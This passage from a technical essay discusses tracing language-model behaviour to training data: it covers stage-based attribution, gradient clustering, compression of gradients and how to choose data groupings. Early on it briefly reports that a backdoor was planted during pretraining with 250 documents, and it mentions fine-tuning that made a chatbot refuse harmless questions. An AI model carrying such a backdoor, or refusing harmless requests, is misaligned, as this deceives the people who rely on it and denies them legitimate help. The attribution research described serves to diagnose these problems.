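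Studies from 2025 and 2026 have traced particular behaviours to data in both stages. The clearest post-training case is a reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained. Its accuracy on harmless safety-related questions dropped, and about two thirds of the drop came from giving less weight to under 3% of the comparisons. A reward model is used to train a chatbot rather than to answer users directly, so the effect on users could be larger or smaller.

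Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor during pretraining with only 250 documents. They also installed one by fine-tuning, so a developer investigating a strange response may have to search the data from both stages. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses gradient-based attribution to trace a similar problem, a loss of safety, back to training documents.

Training stages are a coarse division. They can show that fine-tuning made a chatbot refuse harmless questions, but not which examples caused this, and the pretraining part still contains nearly all of the model's knowledge. An analyst would want to divide each stage further, using categories that suit its data. Pretraining text can be divided by subject and format, while instruction data consists of requests and can use the same categories as the usage figures.

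### Grouping examples by their gradients

The other approach is to derive the branches from the network itself, by grouping examples that push its weights in similar directions. Eric Michaud had done this before the LessWrong discussion. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why loss falls smoothly as networks grow, even though individual abilities often appear suddenly.

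They proposed that a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to

k^−(α + 1)

and that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that use it. After the network has learned n skills, the remaining reducible loss is the sum of the frequencies of all the skills it lacks, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a network with N weights learns a number of skills proportional to N, so

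loss = floor + constant × N^−α

The smooth curve is then an average over many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial task with 500 subtasks that appeared at different frequencies. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly.

To look for such skills in a real language model, they grouped predictions instead of documents. Each sample was one token together with the text before it. For every sample they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights and scaled it to length 1. The dot product of two such gradients is their cosine, c, which they converted to a similarity:

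similarity = 1 − arccos(c)/π

The similarity between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. The researchers then used spectral clustering, which treats the samples as points joined by links whose strengths are the similarities. The main eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links give each sample a short list of coordinates, and samples with similar coordinates go into the same group. The researchers reasoned that if the network uses the same machinery for two predictions, their gradients should overlap on the weights of that machinery.

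Michaud and colleagues applied this to 10,000 tokens and a small Pythia model with 19 million weights outside its embeddings. They kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1, so the model gave each right token a probability above 90%. With 400 clusters, many, but not all, were coherent. In most of them the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason. Others followed a more abstract rule. In one cluster, the model had to continue numerical sequences by adding one to the previous number.

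The cluster sizes are weaker evidence for the theory. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, from which the theory predicts that cluster size falls with rank at a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and some of the curves did not look much like power laws. If the prediction is right, gradient clusters would not solve the problem of skewed data, because the hundredth skill would be used only about 1/147 as often as the most common one.

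A bigger problem for the proposal is that clustering puts each token in a single group. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on an individual token typically improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. If separate skills exist at all, most predictions seem to depend on more than one of them. The researchers called such tokens polygenic, like traits that depend on many genes, and acknowledged that their clustering assumed each token depends on one skill. They also said that there may be no underlying discrete skills, and that skills could depend on one another. In the later pruning experiments by Michaud and two colleagues, narrow skills relied on simpler ones, which supports the last possibility.

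### When the clusters are calculated

Gradients change during training, so the clusters do too. In the one-weight network, two gradients can only point the same way or opposite ways. At the start, with w = 0, the gradients are −1 for animal text, −3 for plant text and +2 for fungus text, so clustering puts animals with plants. At the end, with w = 1.10, they are +0.10, −1.90 and +3.10, so clustering puts animals with fungi. An analyst therefore can't rely on the finished network's gradients alone to learn what a cluster did during training.

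*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes POLCA, a method that finds the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature and clusters tokens by how much movement along each direction lowered their loss over training. In one experiment, a network learned to add three-digit numbers, which requires a skill for each digit of the answer and the skill of carrying a 1 to the next column. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digit skills but not carrying, since carries made up at most 51% of any cluster. POLCA did find clusters for carrying. For each direction, it set aside an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens, which suggests that each direction was irrelevant to learning many of them.

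This is encouraging for the proposal, because carrying is a real part of addition and nobody had to label it in advance. But the researchers knew to look for it. In ordinary text, an analyst would have to read each cluster and guess what its tokens have in common.

### Do gradient clusters match human categories?

Studies of fine-tuning data have had mixed results. *GradientSpace* (2025) clustered a dataset with four labelled domains: finance, creative writing, mathematical reasoning and coding. One cluster's most characteristic words came from finance ("stock", "tax", "loan") and another's from code ("def", "int", "import"). A third had words from both, such as "function", "return", "price" and "calculate". A fourth had explanatory words, such as "because" and "however", which could belong to any subject.

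*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a closer match within a single domain. The researchers grouped coding instructions into four clusters by their gradients in CodeLlama-7B, a model for programming. They then read 400 examples and found that 328, or 82%, belonged to their cluster's main category, such as algorithms and data structures. This figure is probably too high, because they chose each cluster's category after looking at its examples.

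*DIDS* (2025) argues for sorting text by gradients rather than by human labels for source or meaning. It considers such labels superficial because mathematical proofs and computer programs often push a model's weights in similar directions despite their different subjects. Its own procedure starts with categories based on meaning and then uses gradients to divide each one. An analyst could do the same to get branches that have names and reflect how the network learns.

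Gradient clusters might also leave smaller interactions between branches. Two groups of text that teach the same thing are likely to have similar gradients, so clustering tends to put them, and their redundancy, in a single branch. Some interactions would remain, because even branches with perpendicular gradients can interact.

### The author's two objections

The LessWrong author doubted gradient clustering because it needs a lot of computing resources and because data points are only fragments of things in the world. The first objection was a good one in 2024, and Michaud and colleagues also called their method unscalable, but the objection is much weaker now. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a method that, for a model with 8 billion weights, compresses the gradient of one training example from 16 gigabytes to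 less than 16 kilobytes. Storing gradients for a million examples would then take less than 16 gigabytes instead of 16 petabytes.

Gradients can be compressed because clustering depends only on the similarities between them. Multiplying every gradient by the same suitably scaled random matrix, with far fewer rows than the gradient has entries, gives short vectors whose dot products match those of the original gradients on average. For two unrelated gradients, compressing each to k numbers typically changes their cosine by about 1/√k, or 0.03 when k is 1,024.

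The random matrix can be too large to use. For 8 billion weights and 1,024 rows, it would have over 8 trillion entries. *Follow the Gradient* avoids forming the full matrix by working with the vectors that make up each layer's gradient. The gradient is a sum over the tokens in the document, and each token contributes the product of two vectors, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The method projects each vector down to 32 numbers before multiplying, which reduces the layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 table. It then approximates the table by the product of two vectors of 32 numbers and stores only those 64 numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, they replace a gradient of nearly 17 million numbers.

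This second step comes from *LoRIF* (2026), which reports that even such strong compression keeps useful information for attribution. It found that, with a fixed amount of storage, a larger table stored crudely worked better than a smaller one stored accurately. *GraSS* (2025) instead speeds up the compression by ignoring most entries. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one version was up to 165% faster than the existing approach.

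Of these, the one-bit method was tested on the largest models, instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 with up to 32 billion weights. It used under 16 kilobytes per example and remained competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage. The comparison measured how well each method reproduced a reference ranking of influential examples, so a compressed ranking can score well and still share the errors of influence functions.

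Compression saves storage, but computing each example's gradient still takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as training on it once. This is practical for a few million examples, but doing it for all of a model's pretraining text would roughly repeat the pretraining computation. An analyst could instead cluster a sample and train a small classifier to assign the rest to clusters, much as Wettig and colleagues did for topics.

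An analyst can use compressed gradients to group the examples, then add up full-length gradients or updates for each group, since a compressed gradient can't be subtracted from the network.

Compression cannot answer the author's other objection. A mushroom recipe is about cooking as well as fungi, and its gradient is probably more like that of a leek recipe than that of a field guide to mushrooms. The clusters found so far fit this. They contain number sequences, programming tasks and words of explanation, and Gordon and colleagues found similar groups when they clustered tokens by susceptibility.

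So the author was probably right that clusters won't recover the branches of the world. Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. People ask chatbots to continue a sequence, explain a bill or fix a program, and the clusters seem to pick out tasks of this kind. For explaining such use, branches that follow the text may well be better than branches that follow the world.

### Choosing between the schemes

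The most useful branches are those someone can act on. A publisher who wants to know what its archive contributed needs a branch defined by source, even if its books cover every subject. A developer who finds that a model refuses harmless questions should start with training stages, because each stage usually involves different people and datasets. Branches defined by subject are the right choice for questions about knowledge, such as whether a model could do without certain chemistry papers. Format seems more promising for explaining writing tasks, since shortening an email depends more on how emails look than on what they are about.

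Gradient clusters are harder to act on because they have no names and depend on the model that produced them. A developer who retrains on different data may get different clusters, so a cluster is a poor way to define which text to remove. Clusters are more useful for checking a set of branches chosen by people. For example, if half of the code branch clusters with mathematics and the other half with web design, a single effect for "code" will hide the difference.

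The analyst can also compare schemes by how differently their branches affect the queries. Suppose that a division by subject gives two branches, science and entertainment, and that each lowers the loss by 0.01 on email editing and by 0.01 on tutoring. Because each branch helps both tasks equally, this division can't explain why a model is better at one than the other. Dividing the same text by format might instead give a branch of letters that lowers the loss on email editing by 0.02 and does nothing for tutoring, and a branch of textbooks that does the reverse. The total effect on each task is the same, but the second division shows where each ability comes from.

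The schemes can be combined in a tree that splits the data first by training stage, then by format for pretraining or type of request for post-training, and then by subject. This tree is one candidate for the "more pragmatic model" that the LessWrong author thought would be necessary. For a network of a billion weights trained with Adam, running totals for all 576 of Wettig and colleagues' combinations of topic and format would take about 4.6 terabytes. After training, the developer could add the groups together by format or by topic, without having to decide in advance which grouping users' queries would require.
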